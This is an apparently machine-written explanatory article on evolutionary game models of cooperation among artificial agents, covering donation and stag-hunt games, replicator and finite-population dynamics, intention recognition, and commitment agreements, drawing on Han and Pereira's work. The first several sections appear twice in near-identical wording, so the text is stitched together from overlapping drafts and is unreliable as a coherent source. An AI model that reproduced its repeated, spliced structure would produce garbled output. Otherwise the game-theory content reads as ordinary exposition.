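# Evolutionary game models of cooperation and moral norms among artificial agents

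## Games, populations and the spread of strategies

Evolutionary game theory studies how the shares of strategies in a population change when those with higher payoffs spread. A strategy here is a fixed rule for what an agent does in each situation of a game, and a payoff is the number the agent receives from an interaction. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, dates the field to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price gave a mathematical account of contests between animals. Economists, social scientists and computer scientists have since adopted it.

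Much of the work concerns cooperation. Helping lowers the helper's own payoff, so an agent that accepts help without giving any (a free-rider) does better than one that gives it. A process that spreads strategies with high payoffs should therefore eliminate the helpers. Yet people and many other organisms do help each other, so researchers look for what lets cooperative strategies survive.

Since about 2011, a group around the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and The Anh Han has brought this question into machine ethics, the attempt to give artificial agents some capacity for moral decisions. Most machine ethics begins with a single agent and a principle. In earlier work of this kind, Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya wrote logic programs that judge whether an agent may divert a runaway trolley onto one person to save five. In *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, they call this the individual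 realm and distinguish it from a collective realm, in which norms arise among many interacting agents. They use evolutionary game theory to study the collective realm.

One argument for using a tool from biology is that the alternatives are flawed. Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021), in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, argue that a machine fitted to the moral choices people usually make would inherit their mistakes, since consensus is no reliable sign of what is right, and that criteria taken from an established moral theory can be expected to make existing injustices worse. They prefer to work from the bottom up, letting strategies compete and observing which ones last. Han and Pereira, in *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*, add the premise of functionalism, which holds that a mental state is defined by its role in producing behaviour, whatever material carries out that role. If functionalism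 is right, we can learn something about guilt or forgiveness from a simulation that reproduces its role.

These models are only partly "bottom up", however, because the researcher still chooses the competing strategies and sets the payoffs. A simulation can show that a strategy outlasts the others included under those payoffs, but it doesn't show how that strategy would fare against ones that were left out.

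### The games

The simplest game in this literature is the donation game. Each of two players either cooperates, giving the other a benefit b at a cost c to itself, or defects, giving nothing at no cost. The benefit b is greater than the cost c. The entries below are the row player's payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c | −c |
| **Defect** | b | 0 |

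A player earns c more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. But if both defect, each gets nothing instead of the b − c they would each get if both cooperated. A game is called a prisoner's dilemma when defection is always the better reply but mutual defection is worse for both players than mutual cooperation. The name comes from a story about two suspects who each gain by confessing, whatever the other does, but who would both serve less time if both kept silent than if both confessed.

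When the same two players meet many times, their strategies can respond to earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its own last move if that move earned one of the two good payoffs (b or b − c) and otherwise switches. The two strategies differ most after a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then take turns defecting. Two win-stay-lose-shift players return to cooperation within two rounds. After the accidental defection, the victim has a bad payoff and switches to defection, while the offender has earned b and defects again. Both then earn nothing, so both switch back to cooperation. Han and Pereira's group uses these two strategies as the standard opponents for any new strategy in the repeated game.

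The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of M players may put c into a common pot, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among all M, whether or not they contributed. Each contribution returns only rc/M to the contributor, which is a net loss when r is smaller than M. With five players, c = 1 and r = 3, everyone gains 2 if all contribute, but a lone free-rider gains 2.4.

In the stag hunt, the obstacle to cooperation is instead uncertainty about what the partner will do. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch hares alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a failed solo attempt 0, while hunting hare is worth 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if both hunt hare. Neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who is sure to hunt stag, but a hunter whose partner doesn't turn up gets nothing. Group versions require a minimum number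 of hunters to catch the stag.

### Spread in a very large population

To get from a game to a population, suppose every agent meets every other equally often. The replicator equation then describes how the share x of a strategy changes:

dx/dt = x · (payoff of the strategy − average payoff in the population)

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. Cressman and Tao (2014), in *The replicator equation and other game dynamics*, call the equation the first and most important dynamics in the field. For the donation game it reduces to dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x), where x is the share of cooperators and c is the cost of helping. Cooperators therefore decline whenever both types are present. With c = 1, their share falls from 99 per cent to below 1 per cent in a little over nine units of time. The benefit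 to the recipient, b, does not appear in the equation because cooperators and defectors in a well-mixed population receive help equally often.

Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. Formally, the established strategy must earn more against itself than the newcomer earns against it or, if the two tie, more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own kind. Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*. In the donation game, cooperation is not stable, but defection is, since a defector among defectors gets 0 and a cooperator among them gets −c.

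Both strategies are stable in the stag hunt, so researchers use risk dominance to decide which one to expect. The risk-dominant strategy does better against a partner equally likely to play either way, and it also wins from a wider range of starting points. With the payoffs above, hunting stag earns an average of (4 + 0)/2 = 2 against such a partner, and hunting hare earns (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Hare is therefore risk dominant, even though everyone would be better off if all hunted stag. In the replicator equation, stag hunters take over only if they start as more than two thirds of the population.

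### Spread in a finite population

The replicator equation leaves out chance, which matters in a population of a hundred. A lone cooperator may happen to be copied a few times in a row, and a strategy can disappear even though it earns well. Most of the models by Pereira, Han and their colleagues therefore include chance. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) put this type of model into the form now in general use.

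At each step, chance picks two agents. One of them compares its own payoff with that of the other, the model, and adopts the model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(payoff of model − own payoff)))

This is social learning, and β is the selection strength. At β = 0 the formula gives one half whatever the payoffs, and the population changes by pure chance. When β is very large, agents practically always copy whoever earns more and never whoever earns less. In between, agents sometimes copy a worse strategy, which gives a disadvantaged strategy a small chance of spreading. The function comes from statistical physics, where β would be an inverse temperature. It is one of many imitation rules, but Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, report that a large variety of processes lead to the same result when selection is weak, so the choice of rule matters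 less in that range. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (June 2026) still lists it among the common ways of modelling evolution in a population.

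## Games, populations and the spread of strategies

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how the shares of strategies in a population change when strategies with higher payoffs spread. A strategy here is a fixed rule for what an agent does in each situation of a game, and a payoff is the number the agent receives from an interaction. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) dates the field to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price gave a mathematical account of contests between animals. Economists, social scientists and computer scientists have since adopted the theory.

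Much of the work concerns cooperation. Helping lowers the helper's payoff, so an agent that accepts help without giving any (a free-rider) does better than one that gives it. A process that spreads high-payoff strategies should therefore eliminate the helpers. Yet people and many other organisms help each other, so researchers look for what lets cooperative strategies survive.

Since about 2011, a group around the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and The Anh Han has brought this question into machine ethics, the attempt to give artificial agents some capacity for moral decisions. Most machine ethics begins with a single agent and a principle, as did Pereira's own earlier work. He and Ari Saptawijaya wrote logic programs that determine whether an agent may divert a runaway trolley onto one person to save five. In *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, Pereira and Saptawijaya call this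 the individual realm and describe a collective realm alongside it, in which norms arise among many interacting agents. They study the collective realm with evolutionary game theory.

The case for using a tool from biology is partly that the alternatives are unsatisfactory. Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021), in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, argue that a machine fitted to the moral choices people usually make would reproduce their mistakes, since consensus is not a reliable sign of what is right. They expect that criteria taken from an established moral theory would make existing injustices worse. They prefer to work from the bottom up, letting strategies compete and observing which ones last. Han and Pereira, in *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*, add the philosophical premise of functionalism, which holds that a mental state is defined by its role in producing behaviour, whatever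 material carries out that role. If that is right, a simulation that reproduces the role of guilt or forgiveness is evidence about guilt or forgiveness.

These models are only partly "bottom up", because the researcher still chooses the competing strategies and sets the payoffs. A simulation can show that a strategy outlasts the chosen rivals under those payoffs, but not how it would do against other strategies.

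### The games

The simplest game in this literature is the donation game. Each of two players either cooperates, giving the other a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself, or defects, giving nothing at no cost. The entries below are the row player's payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

Defecting earns a player c more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. But two defectors get nothing, while two cooperators get b − c each. A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which defection is always the better reply but mutual defection is worse for both players than mutual cooperation. The name comes from the story of two suspects who each gain by confessing, whatever the other does, but who would both serve less time if both kept silent than if both confessed.

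When the same two players meet repeatedly, their strategies can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its own last move if that move earned one of the two good payoffs (b or b − c) and otherwise switches. The two strategies differ most after a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then take turns retaliating. Two win-stay-lose-shift players return to cooperation within two rounds. The victim earned a bad payoff and switches to defection, while the offender earned a good one and keeps defecting. Both then earn nothing, so both switch back to cooperation. Han and Pereira count both strategies among the most successful for the repeated game and use them as opponents for agents that can predict a partner's next move.

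The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of M players may put c into a common pot; the experimenter multiplies the total by r and divides it equally among all M, whether or not they contributed. Each contributor therefore gets back only rc/M from their own contribution, which is a loss if r is smaller than M. With five players, c = 1 and r = 3, everyone has a net gain of 2 if all contribute, but a single free-rider among four contributors gains 2.4.

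The stag hunt poses a different problem. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch hares alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a failed solo attempt is worth 0, while hunting hare is worth 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if both hunt hare. A hunter gains nothing by deserting a partner who is sure to hunt stag, but if the partner might not, hunting stag risks a payoff of 0. In group versions, the hunt succeeds only if a minimum number of hunters take part.

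### Spread in a very large population

To get from a game to a population, suppose every agent meets every other equally often. The replicator equation then describes how the share x of a strategy changes:

dx/dt = x · (payoff of the strategy − average payoff in the population)

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Cressman and Tao (2014), in *The replicator equation and other game dynamics*, call it the first and most important dynamics in the field. For the donation game it reduces to dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x), where x is the share of cooperators and c is the cost of helping. This rate is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperators decline from any mixed starting point. With c = 1, a population that is 99 per cent cooperators falls below 1 per cent in a little over nine units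 of time. The benefit b does not appear in the equation because cooperators and defectors in a well-mixed population receive help equally often.

Maynard Smith and Price's concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which Maynard Smith credited to Price, describes the end point of such a process. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. The established strategy must earn more against itself than the newcomer earns against it or, if the two tie, more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself. Cooperation is not stable in the donation game, but defection is, since a defector among defectors gets 0 and a cooperator among them gets −c.

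In the stag hunt both strategies are stable, so stability alone gives no reason to expect one over the other. Researchers therefore ask which strategy is risk dominant, meaning which does better against a partner equally likely to play either way. The risk-dominant strategy also wins from the wider range of starting points. With the payoffs above, hunting stag earns a total of 4 + 0 = 4 against the two possible partners and hunting hare earns 3 + 2 = 5, so hare is risk dominant even though everyone would be better off if all hunted stag. Under the replicator equation, stag hunters take over only if they start with more than two thirds of the population.

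### Spread in a finite population

The replicator equation leaves out chance, which matters in a population of a hundred. Several agents in a row may happen to copy a lone cooperator, and a strategy can vanish even though it earns well. Pereira, Han and their colleagues therefore work mostly with finite populations, using a process that Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco analysed for every strength of selection in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006).

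At each step, chance picks two agents. One of them compares its own payoff with that of the other, the model, and adopts the model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(payoff of model − own payoff)))

This is social learning, and β is the selection strength. At β = 0, the formula gives one half whatever the payoffs, and the population changes by pure chance. When β is very large, agents practically always copy whoever earns more. At intermediate values, agents sometimes copy a worse strategy, which gives a disadvantaged strategy a small chance of spreading. The function comes from statistical physics, where β would be an inverse temperature. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, report that a large variety of processes lead to the same result when selection is weak, so the choice of imitation rule matters less, at least in that range.

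Imitation alone ends with everybody playing the same strategy. The fixation probability is the chance that the whole population ends up copying a single agent with a new strategy. To calculate it, take a population of N agents in which j play the new strategy, and let γ(j) be the probability of losing one of them at the next step divided by the probability of gaining one. Under the imitation rule above, γ(j) is simply exp(−β × the newcomers' payoff advantage). The fixation probability is then

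1 / (1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)···γ(N−1))

If payoffs make no difference, every γ equals 1 and the result is 1/N, the benchmark for pure chance. A strategy at a disadvantage has γ above 1 at every step, so the products grow quickly.

New strategies enter by mutation, when an agent occasionally adopts a strategy at random. Researchers usually assume that mutations are so rare (at a rate well below 1/N², according to Traulsen and Hauert) that each new strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. The population is then uniform nearly all the time, so researchers only need to track its jumps between uniform states. The probability of a jump is the probability that the right mutant appears multiplied by its fixation probability. These jump probabilities determine the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run. *Institutional Incentives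 for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) and *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) both use this method. A result of 70 per cent cooperation means that the whole population cooperates 70 per cent of the time, not that seven in ten agents cooperate at any given time.

With only two strategies, the share of time the population spends in the first is that strategy's fixation probability divided by the sum of both fixation probabilities. Traulsen and Hauert show that in a large population the risk-dominant strategy has the larger share at any selection strength, so the population in the previous example would consist of hare hunters most of the time.

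### The defection baseline

In a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, played in a population of 100 agents with β = 0.1, each agent's payoff is its average over the 99 others. When j agents cooperate, a cooperator receives help from j − 1 others and earns 2(j − 1)/99 − 1, while a defector receives help from j others and earns 2j/99. The defector therefore earns 1 + 2/99, or about 1.02, more than the cooperator, however many cooperators there are. The 1 is the cost of helping, and the 2/99 arises because a cooperator cannot receive its own help.

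A cooperator that compares itself with a defector switches with probability 0.525, and a defector that compares itself with a cooperator switches with probability 0.475. That looks like a mild bias. But γ is now exp(0.102), or 1.107, at every one of the 99 steps a lone cooperator's strategy would have to climb, and the sum in the fixation formula becomes a geometric series:

lone cooperator: (exp(0.102) − 1) / (exp(10.2) − 1) ≈ 0.000004

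lone defector: (1 − exp(−0.102)) / (1 − exp(−10.2)) ≈ 0.097

Under pure chance, either the defector or the cooperator would have a 0.01 probability of taking over the population. The defector's actual probability is almost ten times as high, and the cooperator's is about 2,500 times lower. Over the long run, the population consists entirely of cooperators roughly 0.004 per cent of the time.

Any proposed mechanism for cooperation has to beat this baseline, which depends on the ratio of the two fixation probabilities, exp(β[(N − 1)c + b]). Lowering β to 0.01 raises the all-cooperate share to about 27 per cent without any mechanism to encourage cooperation. Keeping β at 0.1 but shrinking the population to 20 gives about 11 per cent. A reported level of cooperation therefore means little without β and N. Even β can't be compared directly between papers, because Traulsen and colleagues add up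 payoffs over all partners, whereas the calculation above averages them. In a population of 100, the same β therefore acts 99 times as strongly in their model. Raising b slightly reduces the all-cooperate share. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) makes the related point that this imitation rule responds only to payoff differences, so a quantity that cancels out of the difference has no effect.

Repetition is an example of a mechanism that can beat the baseline. Suppose tit-for-tat competes with unconditional defection, each pair plays ten rounds, and each agent's score is its average per round. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round to a defector and earns the full b − c against another tit-for-tat player, so the game becomes a stag hunt in which tit-for-tat is risk dominant. By the same formulas, the population now spends about 97 per cent of its time in the tit-for-tat state. This result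 depends as much on which strategies compete as on the mechanism. If unconditional cooperators are added as a third strategy, defection rises again to about a third, because unconditional cooperators earn the same as tit-for-tat players when the two are mixed, so they can take over by chance, and defectors can then easily invade.

Traulsen and Hauert give an example from the public goods game, with β so large that agents always copy the higher earner. If players can abstain and take a small fixed income instead, defectors displace cooperators, abstainers displace defectors, and cooperators can then start again among the abstainers. The population spends a quarter of its time cooperating, a quarter defecting and half abstaining. Without the option to abstain, it would defect almost all the time. If some cooperators also give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors, a population of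 100 agents consists of these punishers about 94 per cent of the time. But if participation is compulsory, cooperation cannot re-establish itself once it has collapsed, even with punishers.

### What evolves, and in what sense it is moral

These equations do not depend on what carries a strategy from one agent to the next. In the genetic reading, agents inherit strategies and payoffs stand for numbers of offspring; Traulsen and Hauert's examples include competing strains of bacteria and the mating strategies of lizards. In the cultural reading, individuals imitate those who are doing well, which takes very little intelligence. Pereira and colleagues use both readings, treating strategies as genes and, by extension, as memes, or "cultural genes". A software reading suits the uses that Pereira and Saptawijaya have in mind, such as the control of robot swarms. In this reading, a strategy is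 a program, and it spreads because developers keep the version that scored best or because agents replace their own rules with those of a more successful neighbour.

The same mathematics can describe genetic evolution, cultural evolution and the selection of software, but each interpretation needs its own evidence. A genetic explanation requires that cooperation changed how many descendants people left. A cultural one requires that people can observe each other's payoffs and that they copy strategies on that basis. For software, the payoff is whatever score the developers use, so the good that a cooperative program does for other programs will not help it spread unless the score counts it. In *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, O'Connor (2019) argues that biological evolution, cultural evolution and individual learning together shape human moral psychology on different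 timescales, and that all three contribute to guilt. The basic models above leave out individual learning, in which an agent improves its own rule through experience, because their agents only switch from one complete strategy to another.

"Moral" has an equally thin meaning in the basic models. Pereira and Saptawijaya describe the agents in these models as "rather simple-minded" because they act from a predetermined set of actions and have no cognitive abilities. Calling a cooperator moral here means only that it gives up some of its own payoff and another agent benefits. Many philosophers and psychologists would dispute this equation of morality with cooperation. O'Connor cautions that if a model shows altruistic behaviour spreading under certain conditions, any trait that produces the behaviour would spread under them too, whether it is sympathy or fear of punishment. Researchers need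 evidence from psychology, before the modelling starts, to find out which of these traits people have.

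## Recognising intentions and making agreements

The agents described so far react to a partner's last move or to nothing at all. Han, Pereira and Santos (2011), in *Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation*, gave some agents the ability to estimate whether a partner generally means to cooperate and to choose their own move accordingly. The motivation was partly practical. Engineers often make every robot in a swarm identical, so that each can treat the others as copies of itself. When the robots have different designs, a robot may have to infer the others' intentions from their behaviour alone.

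### Predicting a partner's next move

A recogniser, meaning an agent that recognises intentions, remembers the last M rounds it played with each partner. It interprets them with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables that influence one another with given probabilities. This network has three variables. The partner's trust in the recogniser affects the partner's intention, which affects what the partner does.

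The recogniser sees only what the partner does, so it has to reason backwards. It first estimates the partner's trust from its own conduct:

trust = 1/2 + (own cooperative moves − own defections) / 2M

A partner with complete trust intends to cooperate with probability h, and a partner with no trust does so with probability 1 − h. Han and colleagues call h the recogniser's optimism and set it at one half or higher. The more often the partner has cooperated, the more probable its record is under a cooperative intention. The recogniser uses Bayes' rule to combine the evidence from trust and from the record, and cooperates if a cooperative intention is at least as probable as a hostile one.

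The algebra reduces to a short test. Let Q be the partner's cooperative moves minus its defections over the remembered rounds, and let P be the same difference for the recogniser's own moves. The recogniser cooperates when

Q + (2h − 1)P ≥ 0

With h = 0.6, a value used in the simulations, the recogniser gives its own moves a fifth of the weight it gives its partner's. If it remembers only two rounds, it cooperates with a partner that cooperated in both and defects against one that defected in both. If the partner cooperated once and defected once, the recogniser cooperates unless it defected in both rounds itself.

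This rule handles mistakes well. If two recognisers have been cooperating and one defects by accident, the other remembers one cooperative move and one defection from its partner, and no defections of its own, so it keeps cooperating, whereas tit-for-tat would retaliate. If a habitual defector cooperates by accident, tit-for-tat would cooperate in return. The recogniser has been defecting against this partner for some time, so it keeps defecting after a single cooperative move.

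The term "intention recognition" overstates what the recogniser does, which is to estimate a tendency from a weighted count of past moves. Unlike the theory-of-mind agents of cognitive science, it doesn't represent what the partner wants or believes. Han acknowledges that the models use a specialised notion of intention, under which a partner can't change or abandon its intention partway through a series of rounds. He and Pereira justify their interest in intentions partly by the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm that an agent intends from harm that it merely foresees. The recogniser can't draw that distinction, because it counts both kinds of harm as defection.

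### How recognisers fare against other strategies

Han and colleagues put recognisers with a two-round memory into a population of 100, together with unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9, so it lasted ten rounds on average. They repeated the contest with tit-for-tat in place of the recognisers, and again with win-stay-lose-shift. The figures below are the percentage of time the whole population used a given strategy.

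| Strategy competing with unconditional cooperators and defectors | 1% errors, b/c = 2, β = 0.1 | 10% errors, b/c = 3, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | 68 | 91 |
| Tit-for-tat | 54 | 10 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 4 | 0 |

The recogniser's lead over tit-for-tat is modest in the first setting and very large in the second, where the tit-for-tat population spends 86 per cent of its time in universal defection. The settings differ in benefit, selection strength and error rate, so errors alone don't explain the contrast between the columns. But the recogniser's advantage depends on errors, because without them it plays much like tit-for-tat against these opponents.

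Win-stay-lose-shift does badly because it has no lasting defence against an unconditional defector. It switches whenever it earns nothing, so it cooperates with the defector every second round. It does well only if another strategy keeps defectors rare. Tit-for-tat did this when all five strategies were in one population, and win-stay-lose-shift recovered, though recognisers were still the most common strategy most of the time. The contest did not include generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection and so can also repair mistakes. It would have been an interesting opponent, although it is weaker than plain tit-for-tat against defectors.

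Han and colleagues compared memories of two, six and ten rounds and found that recognisers with longer memories defected less against each other and against unconditional cooperators, and cooperated less with defectors. A more optimistic recogniser, with a higher h, tolerates more lapses from a partner with whom it has been cooperating, but takes longer to correct a false first impression if the errors come at the very start. The researchers suggest that h should start low and rise as the relationship goes on.

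These simulations deduct nothing from the recogniser's payoff for memory or calculation. With even a small deduction, unconditional cooperators would outscore recognisers in an error-free population and open the way for defectors, as they do with tit-for-tat. *Corpus-based intention recognition in cooperation dilemmas* (2012), by the same three researchers, studies a recogniser that learns from a collection of earlier games between known strategies. It outlasted the best-known strategies for the repeated game despite errors and a small deduction for cognition. It made up for the deduction by exploiting unconditional cooperators while resisting unconditional defectors. Intention recognition can therefore benefit an agent by identifying whom to exploit, which makes it doubtful as a moral capacity on its own.

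Agents can also reduce the burden of checking by doing it less often. Han describes a later model of trust in which agents check every move at first, then only occasionally once they have seen enough rounds of mutual cooperation. These agents outcompete tit-for-tat when checking reduces payoffs enough to matter. Han expects people to rely on this kind of trust more with artificial agents than with each other, since an artificial agent's actions are often harder to verify.

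### Agreements before a single encounter

Agents need a history to infer each other's intentions from. If two agents meet only once and have no information about each other, one can still ask what the other intends. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013), an agent may propose mutual cooperation before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Arranging the agreement reduces the proposer's payoff by ε. A partner that accepts and then defects must give the proposer compensation δ. If the partner refuses, the two don't play and both get nothing.

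Five strategies compete. *Proposers* offer an agreement, honour it if the partner accepts, and decline to play if the partner refuses. *Cooperators* always cooperate and accept any agreement. *Defectors* always defect and refuse any agreement. *Cheats* accept and then defect. *Acceptors* cooperate if the other player has proposed an agreement and defect otherwise, so they benefit from agreements without giving up any payoff to arrange them. In the donation game, the row player's payoffs are as follows.

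| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Cheat | Acceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | b − c − ε/2 | b − c − ε | 0 | δ − c − ε | b − c − ε |
| Cooperator | b − c | b − c | −c | −c | −c |
| Defector | 0 | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheat | b − δ | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptor | b − c | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two proposers meet, only one has to pay, so each pays ε/2 on average. Han and colleagues leave out agents that propose an agreement and then break it, reasoning that at least one of the included strategies always does better.

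To see when proposers are risk-dominant against cheats, add up what each earns against one partner of either type. A proposer gets b − c − ε/2 from another proposer and δ − c − ε from a cheat. A cheat gets b − δ from a proposer and nothing from another cheat. Proposers are ahead if

(b − c − ε/2) + (δ − c − ε) > b − δ

The benefit b cancels out, leaving 2δ > 2c + 3ε/2, or

δ > c + 3ε/4

With c = 1 and ε = 0.4, the compensation δ must exceed 1.3 for proposers to be risk-dominant against cheats. If b = 2 and δ = 1.3, a proposer earns 0.8 from another proposer and −0.1 from a cheat, for a total of 0.7. A cheat has the same total, because it earns 0.7 from a proposer and nothing from another cheat. Just above δ = 1.3, proposers are therefore risk-dominant even though they still lose slightly against each cheat, because they do well among themselves. A proposer breaks even against a cheat at δ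 = c + ε, which is 1.4 here. This matches Han and colleagues' rule of thumb that a sufficient compensation is roughly the arrangement cost plus the cost of cooperating.

Compensation is no help against acceptors, who never break an agreement. The same comparison for them gives

ε < 2(b − c)/3

or 0.67 in the example. Above this limit acceptors start to displace proposers, and defectors follow, since a population of acceptors has nobody to propose anything and therefore defects throughout.

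Compensation also depends on somebody being able to collect it. If cheats sometimes avoid paying, a proposer receives only p × δ on average, where p is the probability of payment. With p = 1/2, the threshold in the example doubles to 2.6. The payoffs don't specify who collects or how. Pereira, Han and Santos (2014), in *Complex Systems of Mindful Entities*, allow δ to be a deposit, a legal penalty, a loss of reputation or even emotional suffering. This simplifies the mathematics, but it assumes that somebody has already solved the problem of enforcement.

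### Why a larger compensation stops helping

Above a certain level, raising δ hardly increases cooperation any further. In their 2021 review, Pereira and colleagues put this ceiling at about the arrangement cost plus the benefit of cooperation, which is 2.4 in the example. The fixation formulas from the previous section show the levelling-off. In a population of 100 with β = 0.1, proposers hold the population for these shares of the time:

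| Compensation δ | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 2.4 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the all-proposer state | 18% | 31% | 51% | 53% | 57% |

Only cheats ever pay compensation. At δ = b they gain nothing by cheating a proposer, and when δ is somewhat higher they have almost no chance of invading. Unconditional cooperators, whom compensation doesn't affect, limit how long proposers hold the population. They earn more than proposers because they don't pay for agreements, so they occasionally take over. All three kinds of defecting agent can then invade them easily, and after a while proposers return. Han and colleagues report the same cycle.

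Lowering the arrangement cost raises the all-proposer share far more than increasing the compensation does. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 4, the share rises from 57 to about 81 per cent, because cooperators now have only a tiny advantage over proposers. The baseline without agreements was 0.004 per cent.

Pereira and colleagues also warn that excessive penalties would make cooperators unwilling to enter agreements. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the payoffs above, because an honest agent never pays δ, however large it is. The warning would apply to agents who sometimes break agreements by accident.

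To address high arrangement costs, Han and colleagues add proposers who refuse to play unless the acceptor pays half. These cost-sharing proposers are risk-dominant against every kind of free-rider for arrangement costs up to ε = 2(b − c), three times the previous limit, and they need less compensation to deal with cheats. When the arrangement cost is close to zero, though, ordinary proposers do slightly better, because asking for a contribution puts off some willing partners.

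People can also commit to things other than cooperation. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. A responder who can commit to rejecting low offers gets a larger share without increasing the total. Commitments that harm the common good can evolve as well. The 2013 model couldn't have produced such a result because its players can commit only to cooperating.

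### Agreements compared with punishment

Compensation looks much like the costly punishment in the earlier public goods example. The most obvious difference is that a defector can refuse an agreement without penalty but cannot refuse to be punished. Compensation also goes to the victim, so the proposer may recover its costs, which a punisher cannot do.

Han and colleagues ran both mechanisms in the same one-shot dilemma. When arranging an agreement had a low cost, punishers needed a penalty of about 14 times the cost of cooperating to produce as much cooperation as proposers achieved with a much smaller compensation. Imposing the penalty had an equally low cost. The ranking reversed when the cost of arranging an agreement was high, because acceptors displaced the proposers but could not avoid the punishers, who penalise any defection.

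Another weakness of punishment, observed in experiments with people, is that some players punish cooperators. This antisocial punishment can cancel the effect of ordinary punishment, since cooperators now lose payoff too. Agreements offer some protection because an agent owes something only if it accepts an agreement and then breaks it.

Han later studied populations that contained both mechanisms along with antisocial punishers. As Pereira and colleagues summarise the results, proposers kept the antisocial punishers in check, but arranging agreements lowers proposers' payoffs, so ordinary punishers, who cooperate with one another without such arrangements, often replaced them. Cooperation persisted at a significantly higher level than with either mechanism alone. In this model, then, agreements contribute mainly by creating conditions in which punishers can spread.

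### Asking only when in doubt

Arranging an agreement wastes its cost, ε, if the partner would have cooperated anyway. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015) uses intention recognition to avoid this waste. The agent first predicts what its partner will do, then acts on the prediction if it is confident and proposes an agreement if it isn't. *Emergence of Cooperation via Intention Recognition, Commitment, and Apology* (Han, Pereira and colleagues) compares this to a landlord who wants a contract from a stranger but may not bother with one for a close friend.

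They report that the combination raises cooperation most when agreements have a high arrangement cost and cooperation is highly beneficial. This fits the acceptors' limit. If b = 2 and c = 1, an arrangement cost of 1 is too high for an ordinary proposer, but an agent that needs an agreement in only half of its encounters has an average cost of 0.5. However, using prediction this way can mislead an agent, because an acceptor cooperates when somebody proposes an agreement and defects otherwise, so its record of kept agreements doesn't show how it will behave without one. A recogniser that counted those moves as evidence of a cooperative intention would skip the agreement and be exploited.

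### Agreements in groups

In the public goods game, a proposer faces several partners, some of whom may refuse the agreement. Han and his colleagues compared two ways of dealing with refusers, which Pereira and colleagues call avoidance and restriction. Under avoidance, proposers call off the project unless everybody commits. Under restriction, they go ahead but spend extra to limit how much refusers benefit, as a club might offer non-members a poorer service.

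Both methods sustain cooperation if the payoff lost in making agreements is small relative to the benefit. Restriction does better relative to avoidance as groups grow or the public good becomes more valuable, even when restricting access also reduces payoffs considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that nine agents in ten are willing to commit. A proposer in a group of five finds four willing partners about 66 per cent of the time, but in a group of twenty it finds nineteen only 14 per cent of the time. Large groups therefore usually contain at least one refuser, and under avoidance a single refuser can deprive the whole group of a valuable good.

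In another set of models, proposers don't need everyone to commit and go ahead if a minimum number of members do. The best minimum rises with the cost of contributing and with the cost of the agreement. Take the earlier example of five players who each put in 1, with the pot multiplied by 3, and suppose the agreement costs 0.6 in total, shared equally by those who commit. If only two players commit, each spends 1.3 and gets back 1.2. If three commit, each spends 1.2 and gets back 1.8, so proposers should insist on at least three. If the agreement costs 3 in total, three committed players would each lose 0.2, so the minimum rises to four.

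These sums show only whether the project is worthwhile for the committed players, and free-riders in the same group still do better than them. But proposers can match free-riders on average across the population, because in some groups they meet other proposers and start the project, while a group made up entirely of free-riders produces nothing.

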